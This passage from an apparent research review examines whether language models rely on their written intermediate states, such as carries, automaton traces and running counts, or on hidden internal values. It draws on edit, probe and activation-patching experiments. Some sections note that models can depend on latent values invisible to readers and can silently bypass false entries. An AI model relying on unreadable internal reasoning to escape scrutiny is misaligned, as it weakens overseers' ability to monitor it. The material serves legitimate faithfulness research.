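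For larger grids, a simple condition determines which cell to edit. Let *v* be the cell's new value and *A* the most that a path can collect after leaving that cell. If the cell is off the best path, the edit changes the answer only when *v* + *A* exceeds the original answer. For the bottom-left cell above, *A* is 4 and the original answer is 8, so *v* must exceed 4. If the cell is on the only best path, any change to it changes the answer, but lowering it may change the answer only slightly because another path becomes the best. For example, lowering the top-right cell from 4 to 1 reduces the answer only to 7.

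Zhu and colleagues changed a random value in the table, so it's worth asking how often such an edit should matter. They print a 5 × 5 example in which the best path collects 498. Applying the condition to each of its cells, with the replacements that their rule allows, gives three groups:

| Cells | Number | Replacements that change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| On the best path | 9 | all |
| Off the path, but able to overtake it | 5 | 20 to 46% |
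| Off the path and unable to overtake it | 11 | none |

The top-right cell, for instance, holds 163, which can be changed to anything from 100 to 199. None of these values changes the answer, since no path through that cell can get near 498. A cell in the second row holds 117, and editing it changes the answer only if the new value is at least 155. If every cell and every allowed replacement is equally likely, about 58% of the edits leave the answer at 498.

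The test used 4 × 4 grids, where the best path covers 7 of 16 cells instead of 9 of 25, so the share there is probably a bit lower, though it would still be large. If the experimenters compared only final answers, a model that completely ignored its table could have scored around a half on the grid but would have scored zero on multiplication. Comparing all later cells would remove most of this problem, because a changed cell often alters its neighbors even when it doesn't affect the corner.

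The model probably did use the cells in its table, since it used its carries and had no good way to solve larger grids without writing a table. But the two success rates aren't directly comparable. To make them comparable, an experimenter should first apply the rule to each edited table, then calculate how often the model follows edits, counting only those that change the answer. The other edits can serve as a separate control for accidental effects. It's best to exclude edits to the last cell, since the model can follow them by copying.

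### Storing the values as vectors

Zhu and colleagues also tested how much of the written working the model needs. First they removed the words and kept the numbers and symbols, so that "7*2=14, digit 5, carry 1" became "7*2 5 1". A model trained on this shorter form did as well as one trained on the full working, or slightly better.

They then replaced many of the numbers with *latent tokens*, positions that hold a vector (a list of numbers) where a word or digit would normally go. In multiplication, each vector has 20 entries, ten for the possible digits and ten for the possible carries. Each group has a 1 at the correct value and 0 everywhere else. The grid version uses 50 entries, enough for a five-digit number. The model learns to produce the right vector and receives it as input for the next step.

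Accuracy on multiplication was almost the same as with text, and slightly higher for five-digit numbers. On grids it was somewhat lower, dropping 9% for 4 × 5 grids. The grid is the better test of the idea because the vectors replace the entire table, whereas in multiplication the model still writes out the partial results and running totals in ordinary digits.

This suggests that a model can depend on a stored value that a person reading its output can't see. Here, the experimenters designed the code for the vectors, so anyone who knows it can read them. But the setup doesn't require a readable code, and models that learn their own vectors aren't supplied with one.

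But good accuracy doesn't prove that the model uses the vectors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested small models trained to reason in latent vectors. On two sets of logic problems, the models almost always gave the same answer when the vectors were skipped, so their better performance seems to have come from the extra training. On math word problems, the models needed at least some of the vectors, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe could decode the expected steps in 65 to 93% of the problems that the models got right. Decoding can also mislead, since *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) found that patterns researchers had credited to latent reasoning also appear in models without it, even untrained ones.

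For the grid, there is reason to think that the vectors do matter. Zhu and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the next cell's value from the activations at each layer, and the classifiers succeeded only from about layer 20 onwards. If the value appears that late, the lower layers can use it to compute the cell after it only when the model takes the value back as input. When the researchers merged neighboring cells, so that a 3 × 3 set of vectors replaced a 5 × 5 table, the model could no longer compute most values of three or more digits. It could apparently do without a stored cell only when the missing sums were small, much as it could do without the digits when multiplying by 1.

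Zhu and colleagues edited only the written numbers, so they never tested this dependence directly. The test would be easy with a known code. In the 2 × 2 example, an experimenter could change the vector for the bottom-left cell from 3 to 6 and see whether the model answers 10.

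## A false running state: an automaton's trace and a ledger's counter

In Zhu and colleagues' multiplication task, a changed carry affects a few digits, and then the model starts a new block. A running total has no such breaks because each entry comes from the one before, so if the model works from the record, one false entry makes all the later ones false. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, changed entries in such a record, and Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, changed a running count. In both experiments the model depended heavily on the latest entry. But when Zhang and colleagues trained a model on records containing false entries, it learned to give the correct next entry anyway.

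### One state after another

A *finite state automaton* is a machine that is in one of a fixed set of states. Its current state and the next input determine which state it moves to. For example, a light switch is either off (0) or on (1). An input of 1 flips it, and an input of 0 leaves it unchanged. Starting from off, the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 give the states 1, 1, 0, 1. Working out these states is called *state tracking*.

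Suppose a model has written 1, 1, 0 and the next input is 1, so the next state should be 1. If an experimenter changes the last entry from 0 to 1, the next state should be 0. Changing the first entry instead should leave the next state at 1, because the rule uses only the latest state. Changing any earlier entry is therefore an answer-preserving edit.

Zhang and colleagues used three automata with 60 states each. One works like the minute hand of a clock. Its states are the numbers from 0 to 59, and each input moves the hand forward, so an input of 15 moves it from 50 to 5. In the hardest one, the states are 60 of the possible arrangements of five objects, and each input rearranges them. The researchers trained small transformers, mostly with 124 million parameters, to read a whole list of inputs and then write the state after each one.

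The models learned this almost perfectly. They also passed a test designed to catch shortcuts that use only the input. Each training list used inputs from one subset, such as the numbers below 30, while the test lists mixed the subsets. A model relying on patterns in the inputs should have struggled with the mixed lists. Their success is some evidence that the models used the states they had written, but editing those states is a more direct test.

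### What an accuracy of 0.017 can show

A false latest entry in the trace reduced accuracy on the next state to 0.017, while false states elsewhere in the trace did almost no harm. The model's accuracy therefore depends specifically on the latest entry being correct.

Suppose the minute hand is at 50, the experimenter changes the entry to 20, and the next input is 15. A model that follows the edit writes 35, one that bypasses it writes 5, and 58 other answers are possible. Accuracy counts only how often the model writes 5, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show that the model followed the false entry.

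The score of 0.017 is about what random guessing would give (1/60 ≈ 0.0167). A model that always followed the false state would score exactly 0, because the same move takes two different minute-hand positions to two different positions, so a false state always leads to a false next state. The other two automata have the same property. A score of 0.017 could also come from a model that follows 98% of the edits and bypasses the rest. If the false states were drawn at random and sometimes matched the true state, a model that always followed them would also score 1/60.

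Counting the wrong outputs that match the rule's result for the false state would show whether the model followed that state or guessed, without any new runs. About 1 in 60 would match if it guessed, and nearly all would match if it followed the false state. Zhang and colleagues report only the accuracy.

Their analysis of the network makes following the more likely explanation. By copying activations from one prompt into another, they found that attention brings the current input to the position of the latest written state, where the last few layers combine the two. They could match 90% of the relevant neurons in the last layer to a particular resulting state. These neurons respond to pairs of an input and a previous state. When the experimenter writes 20 in place of 50, the pair (15, 20) is no different from one the model has seen many times in training, so the model should produce 35.

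### Training on traces with false entries

Zhang and colleagues then trained a model on traces in which the latest state was sometimes false. When the latest state was false, its accuracy was 0.896, up from 0.017.

Following an edit always gives a wrong state here, so an accuracy of 0.896 means that the model follows at most about a tenth of the edits. This is a success for a developer who worries about occasional slips, but close to a failure for someone who wants to steer the model by changing its record. Low accuracy couldn't have established that the model was following the edits.

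Accuracy on ordinary problems wouldn't reveal such a change. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B on written steps that include an input state and an output state, with 5 to 20% of the steps corrupted. The model's accuracy hardly changed, but the corruption may still have altered how it uses its written states.

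Zhang and colleagues' trained model can evidently determine the true state without relying on its latest entry, but as with the edited program traces, it may still rely on that entry when the entry is correct.

### How the model recovers the true state

To find this route, Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read states from the activations at the position of the false entry. The false state was readable until the last layer, where the correct next state appeared.

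Their explanation is that the model retrieves the true state from one position earlier. Suppose the correct entries are 30 and then 50, and the experimenter changes the 50 to 20. When the model processed the 30, it was already computing the next entry, so the activations at that position may encode 50. Changing the later entry can't alter those activations. The model could retrieve the 50 from them, add the input of 15 and write 5.

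To check this, they stopped the last layer from attending to the earlier position, where the 30 is. The classifier's score for the correct next state dropped from above 0.9 to nearly zero. In a model trained without false entries, the same change made little difference.

This is good evidence that the earlier position matters, but it's less clear what the model takes from it. The position holds both the written 30 and whatever the model computed there, and blocking attention removes both. A model that read the 30 could work out 30 + 20 + 15 without a stored 50. This is plausible because Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on traces with missing steps learn to compute two or three transitions in one forward pass, using successive layers. But they blocked attention only in the last layer, where the model would have little computation left for two more steps, so it seems more likely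 that the model reads a 50 it has already computed. It would then need to have computed the 50 before the last layer. In the model trained on clean traces, the last layer accounted for 72% of the rise in the correct state's score, so training on false entries presumably moved some of this computation to earlier layers.

The comparison with the other model is also hard to interpret without knowing which traces it used. On traces with a false latest entry, a model trained without noise almost never reaches the correct next state, so its score would already be near zero and blocking attention couldn't lower it. The comparison is informative only if the traces were correct. These are also classifier scores, and it would be more convincing to show that the model's written answer reverts to the false one when the model can't attend to the earlier position.

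Either way, the model bypasses the false entry without showing it in the text, since it writes only states. But retrieving the true state this way should work only for a few steps. If the experimenter replaces the last several entries with a consistent false trace, in which each entry follows correctly from the false one before it, the model would have to carry the true states along in its activations. A position can use only what earlier layers have left at the position before it, so by this route each additional false entry takes up at least one more of the model's twelve layers. Accuracy should therefore fall as the false stretch grows, unless the model finds another way to compute the state from the inputs. He and colleagues demonstrated the same limit on unwritten computation by erasing the written steps.

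Developers already train larger models to recover from bad starts. *DenoiseRL* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to continue from the beginnings of a weaker model's wrong solutions to math problems, rewarding only correct final answers. The average score on five benchmarks was 42.2 for the smaller model and 44.9 for the larger one, compared with 39.6 and 43.0 when the same reinforcement learning started each problem from scratch. The models reasoned in prose, so they could announce a correction instead of recovering silently. In a similar case in *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026), a trained model checked a corrupted stored note against an archive, while the original model copied the note.

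This kind of training improves scores, so it will probably become more common. Models could then follow fewer edits even if they use correct records as much as before.

### Ten too many in a ledger

Serval's experiment avoids the difficulty with 0.017 because it checks for one particular wrong number. Qwen3-8B receives a long series of records, one per message, each containing a short code, two integers and a random token. The model replies with a line that gives the number of records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the integers and the token. If it has seen the code before, it has to report a duplicate instead. Its replies stay in the conversation, and it writes no reasoning before them.

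Without an edit, the model's count was right on all 8,000 lines in 20 runs of 400 steps, and again when Serval repeated the runs on another machine. For the edit, Serval added 10 to the count in one of the model's replies at about step 100, before the reply entered the history, and left the rest of the reply unchanged. If the model had written 101, the history now showed 111. The correct next count was still 102, but continuing from the edited history would give 112.

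Serval looked at the five counts written 16 to 20 steps later. In all 20 runs they were exactly 10 too high, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 83% to 100% for the share of such runs. Random mistakes would not produce the same offset every time, and a model that had worked out the count from another source would have returned to the true value.

The edited entry has to influence only one reply. After that, the model's own lines read 112, 113, 114 and so on, and it can produce each one by adding one to the line before. By the time Serval scored the runs, the history contained at least 15 lines with the new offset and a single jump from 100 to 111. The offset's persistence shows that the model didn't go back and repair the jump.

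### What might produce the offset

Serval had predicted the result and labeled it "pattern continuation" before running the experiment, but afterwards cautioned that the label was too specific. The model would write 112 whether it treated the last count as authoritative, applied a rule of adding 1 to the previous value, or continued the sequence of numbers as it would any regular text.

All of them also depend on the written count, so the result clearly shows dependence. They differ in what they suggest about other records. For example, a habit of continuing number sequences wouldn't help a model update a bank balance, because the changes vary in size.

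An experimenter could distinguish adding 1 from continuing the recent pattern by editing several lines. If the history reads 101, 103, 105, 107 where the true counts are 101 to 104, adding 1 gives 108, continuing the pattern gives 109, and the true count is 105. A better task might be to count only the records whose two integers have an even sum. The model would then have to determine at each step whether to add 1 or 0, and could not rely on the pattern alone.

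The task tells the model to carry the previous value forward, so a model that followed instructions would write 112, even though 112 is strictly wrong as a count of the records processed. Compliance isn't guaranteed, since the largest Qwen model that Somov and colleagues tested ignored most edits to program traces even when the prompt told it to trust them. Still, 20 out of 20 on a task that asks for this behavior is weak evidence about tasks that don't.

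### A reminder against the history

In a second set of 20 runs, Serval made the same edit and placed the line "last valid counter = N", with the true value, before every later message. All 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps, usually on the next one. The model can therefore write the correct count once the prompt states it, so the offset in the first set came from the source it used for the count, not from an inability to correct it.

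This shows that the model follows the reminder over the history, but not that it does so because the reminder is correct. The experiment didn't test a correct history with a reminder that is 10 too high. If the model followed that reminder too, it would be using the most recent or most explicit value, whether or not it was correct. The reminder also came from the experimenter's count, so the model's use of it isn't evidence that the model knew the true value all along.

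In a later experiment, Serval tested the reminder with a block of irrelevant text before every message. The irrelevant text alone is enough to disrupt the count. Serval did 20 runs of 200 steps under each condition.

| Added before the messages | Runs with a wrong count | Lines with a wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Irrelevant text and a neutral line | 19 of 20 | 43% |
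| Irrelevant text and the true count, every time | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Irrelevant text and the true count, once after the first error | 15 of 20 | 21% |

The neutral line had as many tokens as the reminder, so the extra length can't explain the benefit. The wording might contribute, since "last valid counter" sounds like an instruction to use the number.

Of these, the single reminder is closest to what a person would do on noticing a mistake. It had no visible effect in five of the 15 runs that went wrong, where the next count continued from the model's own wrong value. In eight runs the count was right for at least five steps, but in four of those it later went wrong again. The irrelevant text kept coming, so some relapses may be new mistakes rather than a return to old values. Adding a correction to the conversation leaves the false entries in place, so someone who wants to correct a running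 record should probably edit the latest entry instead.

These results come from one small model, run without reasoning, on a count that always goes up by 1. Serval warns against extending them to harder arithmetic.

### Wrong sums and wrong updates

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave the model a harder record to keep. The model receives a dictionary that assigns an integer from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn it gets a word, looks up its value and adds it to a running sum. Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

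Accuracy needs a careful definition here. Suppose the true sum is 57, the sum written in the history is 60, and the next word is worth 46.

| Model's answer | How it got there | Compared with the true sum | Compared with the previous entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | follows the false sum | wrong | right |
| 103 | recovers the true sum | right | wrong |
| 98 | makes some other mistake | wrong | wrong |

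Zhang and colleagues used the comparison with the true state. Sinha and colleagues instead count a turn as correct if the model made the right change to the previous sum, whether or not that sum was right. A model that perfectly follows a false sum therefore gets a perfect score.

*Dude, Where's My State?* describes a run in which an agent gave 45 wrong answers in a task with 64 sums that build on earlier results. In 19 cases it lacked a number it needed, and in the other 26 it correctly added numbers that were already wrong. The agent never made an independent calculation error, although counting its wrong answers would suggest that it is bad at addition.

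Other statistics are harder to interpret without knowing how steps were scored. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1% for steps after a correct step and 8.9% for steps after a wrong one. The higher rate doesn't show whether the models recovered from a mistake or continued from it. If a step counted as wrong when its state differed from the true state, the models recovered from most mistakes, but if it counted as wrong when the update from the previous written state was incorrect, they mostly updated the false state correctly.

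### Errors in the history make updates worse

Sinha and colleagues found that when models didn't reason before each answer, their accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, even if the whole history was correct. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. They call this further drop *self-conditioning*, and larger models were no less prone to it.

By the paper's definition of accuracy, this is a failure to follow, because the models became worse at adding the right value to the sum they were given. Some of the "wrong" updates could in principle be recoveries of the true sum, but that is unlikely for these models. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, couldn't reliably add two words' values in one turn, so it almost certainly couldn't have recomputed the sum of a hundred.

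Their explanation is that a language model learns to continue text consistently with what came before, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely. *Contextual Drag* provides some support. Across 11 models and eight reasoning tasks, failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10 to 20%, and the new errors resembled the old ones in structure. This resemblance is more specific than a general loss of accuracy, but it isn't the same as calculating from a particular wrong value.

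In Serval, by contrast, Qwen3-8B went on counting perfectly from a false value. Serval points out that adding 1 is much easier than looking up a number and adding two digits. The difference may also come from the histories. After Serval's edit, every line but one is a correct update of the line before, whereas if an experimenter inserts a new random error in every turn, nearly every update breaks the rule. One could test whether this matters by giving the same model two false histories of the running sum, one with a constant offset of 10 and one with a new error each turn. If accuracy fell only with the second history, the cause would be the broken updates rather than the false sum.

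### Reasoning before each answer

When Sinha and colleagues let Qwen3 models reason before answering, the effect disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Under the stated scoring, flat accuracy with reasoning would mean that the models reliably added to the false sum, not that they noticed it was false. But Sinha and colleagues report that the reasoning didn't refer back to earlier turns, which is a little puzzling, because a running sum has to start from an earlier total. If the models had recomputed the total from all the words, and the scoring had used the true total, the same flat accuracy would mean that they ignored the false sum. Counting answers like 106 and answers like 103 would show which happened.

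Gemma 3 models, which had no comparable training in reasoning, did worse after a history with errors even when asked to reason step by step. The comparison with the Qwen3 models isn't quite fair, since Gemma 3's history contained the faulty working as well as the wrong sums, while Qwen3's contained only the earlier answers. When the models were told to check the previous sum and recalculate the whole history before each turn, Gemma 3 improved at first but then ran out of space for text, and the Qwen3 models sometimes made new mistakes while checking.

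Showing only the most recent turns was a simpler remedy and worked better for Gemma 3 12B. This leaves fewer of the model's past errors in the context, but it also removes most of the words needed to recompute the total. Any updates it still gets right must start from a sum written in those turns, much as in a record-only control.

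## Changing the internal value while the written state stays the same

Every edit so far changed the text. Changing B's entry in the coin record from 5 to 9 also changes the activations that the model computes at that position. Later steps depend on the record only through those activations, which may hold more than the printed number. An experimenter can separate the activations from the printed number by changing the activations directly and leaving the text alone.

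In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve trained models to write a running state, then changed the internal value while leaving the written state the same. The models mostly continued from the changed internal value rather than the written one.

### Reading activations and changing them

The activations at one token form its *residual stream*, a list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. *PatchLens* (2026) describes it as the model's running state for the token. In early layers the stream mostly identifies the token itself, and in later layers it also contains information from earlier tokens.

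Zhu, Zhang and their colleagues trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to read values from activations. If a probe succeeds, the value is *decodable* at that position and layer. *Activation patching* tests whether the model *uses* the activations by replacing those in one run with those from another and checking whether the output changes. In the coin problem, an experimenter could save the activations at the 9 in one run and insert them at the 5 in another. If the model then answers 10, it has used the inserted value, although the text still shows a 5.

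A value that a probe can decode may have no effect on the answer. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that later layers may never use the value, and that the probe may be detecting something merely correlated with it.

### A state that depends on the order of the moves

Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on a small state-tracking task. The model reads a starting state and up to six moves, then writes the state after each move. Each of the eight states has a visible part, with four possible values, and a hidden part, with two. The visible part depends only on which moves occurred, while the hidden part also depends on their order. The model writes both parts, and the second is called hidden only because counting the moves isn't enough to determine it.

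One version of the task uses the quaternion group, Q₈, whose elements are ±1, ±*i*, ±*j* and ±*k*. We can treat the letter as visible and the sign as hidden. Each move multiplies the current state on the left. Since *ij* = *k* but *ji* = −*k*, swapping the order of moves *i* and *j* gives the same letter with the opposite sign. The other version uses D₈, the group of symmetries of a square.

Suppose the model has written +*k* and the next move is *i*. Since *ik* = −*j*, the next sign should be minus. The experimenters change the internal sign of the current state to minus but leave the written plus in place. The same move takes −*k* to +*j*, so a model that uses the internal value should write plus.

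To find out what to change, they averaged the activations at the sign's position for each state, using separate examples. The difference between two averages shows how the activations encode the sign. At layer 12 of 28, they made the edit

*z*′ = *z* + Π(*μ*(−*k*) − *μ*(+*k*)),

where *z* is the original list of 3,584 numbers, *μ* is the average for a state, and Π keeps only the part of the difference that lies along at most 16 chosen directions. The written states up to that point were all correct, and the experimenters recorded the next sign.

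| Result | Qwen, Q₈ | Qwen, D₈ | Mistral, Q₈ | Mistral, D₈ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next sign agrees with the changed state | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Gap when the next move changes | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Gap when the inserted state has a conflicting continuation | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The Mistral columns come from a repeat with Mistral-7B, a model from another company.

Because there are only two possible signs, an edit that only scrambled the activations would score about 0.5. Control edits to the Qwen models, along random directions or directions outside the chosen ones, scored about 0.02, so the model almost always continued from the original state. These controls match the number of directions but not necessarily the size of the change. Projecting the same difference onto 16 random directions would leave only about 7% of its length, and such an edit might fail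 because it is small.

### A new state or just a new answer?

The edit might have just pushed the model towards writing plus, without changing the state. Shih and colleagues tested this by varying the next move while keeping the edited state fixed. From −*k*, the move *i* leads to +*j*, but the move *j* leads to −*i*. An edit that only favored plus would give the right sign for the first move and the wrong one for the second, so over many such pairs its gap would be zero.

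The gap in the table is the rate at which the output agrees with the actual move minus the rate at which it agrees with the alternative. The two moves imply opposite signs on these items, so a gap of 0.57 means about 79% of outputs agreed with the actual move and 21% with the alternative.

Another possibility is that the edit supplied a finished answer. The model has read all the moves before it starts writing, so its activations may already contain the next state while it writes the current one. Activations taken from another sequence could therefore include that sequence's next state.

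The experimenters therefore inserted the state from a single real sequence whose own next move led to a different sign than the current move would. In our example, the other sequence might be at −*k* with *j* as its next move, which gives a minus. The current move, *i*, takes −*k* to a plus. A model that copied the other sequence's continuation would write minus, but Qwen followed the current move on 80% of items in Q₈ and 90% in D₈. The remaining outputs are ambiguous, because a model that ignored the edit and continued from +*k* would also write minus.

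The model therefore combines the inserted value with whatever move comes next, as it would with a state. The paper's other experiments show that adding a much larger "steering" vector can change an answer without recreating the activations the model naturally uses.

Shih and colleagues also traced where the model retrieves the value. In Q₈, blocking a single attention link in layer 22, from the written sign to the position where the model predicts the next one, removed 94% of the edit's effect. Blocking a similar link from the visible part of the state did almost nothing. In D₈, the route was spread across more links, and blocking four of them together removed 69% of the effect.

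### Models that can read the sign but don't use it

The sign could be decoded perfectly at the edited position in every model, including the original Qwen and a version trained only on final answers, as expected, since the sign is printed there. But only the models trained to write running states used the changed value, while the others scored about 0.5.

Shih and colleagues credit the training on written states, and the comparison supports this because the two fine-tuned versions had the same moves and final answers. In Q₈, probes could barely find the next sign in the other models' activations (0.54 and 0.52, against 0.97 for the model trained on states), so those models probably couldn't have updated the state even without an edit. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that they had a working state and ignored it.

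In the main test, the experimenters supplied the written states. When the model wrote its own, they kept only the runs that were correct up to the edit, 46% of runs in Q₈ and 77% in D₈. The next sign then agreed with the changed state 90% of the time in D₈ and 66% in Q₈, below the 70% threshold they had set for success. A retained run contains exactly the text the experimenters would have supplied, so the lower rate in Q₈ presumably comes from a different mix of items.

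The edit also affected later states. The final answer agreed with the changed state in 72% of retained runs in Q₈ and 85% in D₈. Later steps can follow the state the model has just written, as they did with the false count in Serval's ledger, so the internal edit doesn't need to last long to have this effect.

### When reasoning restores the original state

In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan transplanted a state that the text never mentions. Their prompts describe where several objects start and then list swaps. Suppose a red object starts at A, a blue one at B and a green one at C. The first line swaps the objects at A and B, and the second swaps those at B and C, so the red object ends at C. If the first line had swapped the objects at A and C instead, the red object would end at B.

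The second line is the same in both versions. In the open model gemma-4-26b, Dai and Fan took the activations on that line from one version and inserted them into the other, from layer 8 upwards. If the model now places the red object at B, those activations must have carried information about the state that the line's text doesn't contain.

The transplant worked only some of the time, but in every setup it worked more often than a sham edit. The sham edit wrote the run's own activations back, so it appeared to work only when the model's ordinary mistakes happened to match the other state. After the real transplant, the model still correctly reported the first swap in every history, so the edit had changed the tracked locations without changing the model's account of the events.

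An earlier design had looked more successful. It used two versions that differed in the last swap and transplanted that line. All 144 answers changed, but when asked what the last line said, the model gave the other version's swap. Dai and Fan discarded the design because the transplant had in effect replaced the text.

The model gave all these answers immediately. Dai and Fan then took 40 histories in which the transplant had changed the answer and let the model reason first. In 38 of the 39 complete replies, it gave the original, correct location. The reasoning restated the starting positions and applied both swaps in order. The reasoning was about 40% longer than without the transplant, but otherwise showed no sign of it.

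So a changed internal state can determine the answer a model gives immediately but have no effect on the answer it gives after reasoning. Shih and colleagues probably got a different result because, although their prompts also contain the whole list of moves, their models had learned to write only the next state, which left no room to start again from the beginning.

### Is the answer there before the steps?

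If a model finds the answer before it starts writing, its written steps might just describe finished work. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, looked for such answers in nine open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. For a typical problem, `A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?`, the model writes `A=1+B, B=2+3, B=5, A=1+B, A=1+5, A=6`. The researchers trained a separate probe for each variable at each position and layer, and counted a value as computed once a probe predicted it correctly more than 90% of the time.

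The table gives the best probe accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B, which they also tested without written steps.

| Setting | Value | Before the output | During the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| With steps | B | 50.5% | 100% |
| With steps | A | 17.9% | at least 97% |
| Without steps | B | 69.1% | 79.2% |
| Without steps | A | 40.8% | 80.7% |

With written steps, neither value passed 90% until the model was working it out in its output. The other models showed the same pattern. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the models compute their answers while writing, and that the written steps faithfully reflect that computation.

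Without written steps, no probe reached 90% accuracy. But this is weak evidence about whether the model had computed the values, because it answered only 77.8% of these problems correctly. If its activations contain the answer it is about to give, a probe scored against the right answer will often be marked wrong when the model is wrong.

Their patching results are more informative. They kept the written steps fixed and replaced activations with ones from another problem, one equation and four layers at a time. Replacing activations in the written steps could change the final answer, while replacing those in the input had little effect. The 5 that the model wrote in `A=1+5` depended strongly on the activations at `B=5` just before it, but not on those at the earlier `B=2+3`. The model seems to have looked up the stored result instead of adding 2 and 3 again. This is good evidence that a model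 with no special training in the task uses its written values.

This result doesn't rule out earlier computation. The steps repeat each equation before solving it, so the model probably doesn't need to go back to the input, whatever is stored there. Probe accuracy for B is also 50.5%, well above chance.

### Testing again with and without written steps

Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, asks what such a probe is reading. The two numbers in its equation determine B, so a probe may predict B fairly well by combining copies of those numbers, even if the model has never added them. Copies can turn up in unexpected places. In one small model, when Merin compared prompts that differed only in a color word in an irrelevant sentence, that word was readable at the end of the prompt with at least 99% accuracy.

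A low probe score is also hard to interpret. In similar comparisons, a digit from the question was clearly present at the end of the prompt, but ordinary probes read it at most 52% of the time, even when trained on 45,000 questions.

Merin repeated Kudo and colleagues' experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. Before the model wrote any steps, a probe read B 64% of the time. To check whether the model had already computed B, Merin compared problems that add the two numbers with problems that subtract them. If the activations held B, they should represent the sum in the first case and the difference in the second. They represented the difference more strongly in both. Merin doesn't conclude that B was absent, because the same pattern appeared in a control a few tokens before the model wrote B.

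So with written steps, the retest can't show whether an internal value for B exists before the model writes it, but it does suggest that the model doesn't use one. In a small check of 40 pairs of problems, replacing all activations from layer 12 upwards, either at the end of B's equation or at the end of the prompt, never changed the B that the model later wrote.

Without written steps, Merin could test more directly whether the model carries B forward to its answer. Consider these two problems:

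| Problem | B | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| `A=4+B, B=1+2; A=?` | 3 | 7 |
| `A=2+B, B=3+2; A=?` | 5 | 7 |

Five tokens lie between B's equation and the position where the model produces the answer. Merin replaced the activations at all five, in every layer, with those from the other problem. If these activations carry B on its own, the replacement moves the 5 into the first problem and the model should answer 4 + 5 = 9, which is not the answer to either problem.

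This happened in only 0.2 to 0.3% of pairs. When Merin instead replaced the activations at the number that differed in B's equation (the 1 and the 3 here), the answer changed as predicted in 88 to 90% of pairs. The activations at the numbers' own tokens continue to matter until about layer 23 of 28. The model therefore appears to combine the numbers late, rather than work out B and pass it along through the later tokens.

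Pairs with equal answers make it easy to detect B carried forward without the answer, but they can't reveal a finished answer carried forward, because both problems would carry the same 7. Merin therefore also used pairs with the same first number and different answers. Replacing the five tokens' activations gave the other problem's answer in about 8% of these pairs, less than the 10% Merin had required for a positive result. Most of this effect came from the equals sign just before the answer, and it could reflect either an answer computed early or copies of the input numbers.

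The retest therefore fits Kudo and colleagues' view that the model doesn't work out B while reading the input and then carry it forward. The retest doesn't confirm their claim about problems with written steps, which remains plausible mainly because of the patching. The retest covers only one model and single-digit numbers. Other models can learn to store unwritten results, as the transformer trained to multiply without written steps did.

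### Readable in one place, used in another

In the problems without written steps, a probe decoded B from the activations at the last token of the prompt 58% of the time. But replacing all the activations at that token with those from the other problem in the pair never changed the answer.

Merin found a clearer case in questions about the capital of the country a city is in. The prompt never names the country. The country was readable at the prompt's last token in 92 to 100% of cases from layer 12 onwards, but replacing that token's activations had no effect in any layer tested, up to layer 20. Replacing the activations at the city's name changed the answer to the other country's capital in 82 to 84% of cases. A probe at the last token would have found the right country in a place where the model doesn't use it.

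In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a vision model counted the objects in an image. In the middle layers, the activations at the objects' positions influenced the model's count, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count well from the activations at those positions, but changing them no longer affected the output.

In written reasoning, a decodable answer may just be the one the model is about to mention. An exploratory intervention in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) had a large effect on which answer the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the intervention.

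### What an edit to the text can miss

If an answer changes to match a text edit, it depends on something at the edited position, but not necessarily on the printed value alone. Shih and colleagues' models stored a value at the written sign and used that value even when it contradicted the sign. In ordinary use the two should agree, because the model computes the stored value from the printed one.

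The activations at a written token can also supply more information than the token itself. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes inserting activations from step-by-step solutions, one position at a time, into a prompt for the answer alone. Some of these activations led the model to the right answer even when the written solution had ended in a wrong one. This shows what the activations can supply in a new run, but it doesn't show that the model used them in its original solution.

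When an answer doesn't change to match an edit, the model may have stored the value the answer depends on at a token that the experimenter didn't edit. In the swap task, the model stored the locations partly on a line that doesn't state them.

But an unwritten value may not be able to replace a written one, even when it can be found. In *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, Zhang and Lu (2026) asked Qwen3.5-9B about the layout of objects in images. The model correctly reported the initial state in 100 of 160 cases, but in 50 of those it failed to apply two changes to that state correctly. Giving it the same state in words fixed all 50. Inserting the state into its activations didn't reproduce this benefit, though the researchers may have chosen the wrong positions or layers.

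## An agent that is given a correct table of file locks

In their image task, Zhang and Lu fixed every failure they had set out to explain by giving Qwen3.5-9B the starting state in words. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) gave the same model and the older Qwen3-8B a correct written state just before the models had to act. Both models could report the state almost perfectly, but they still often broke a rule that depended on it.

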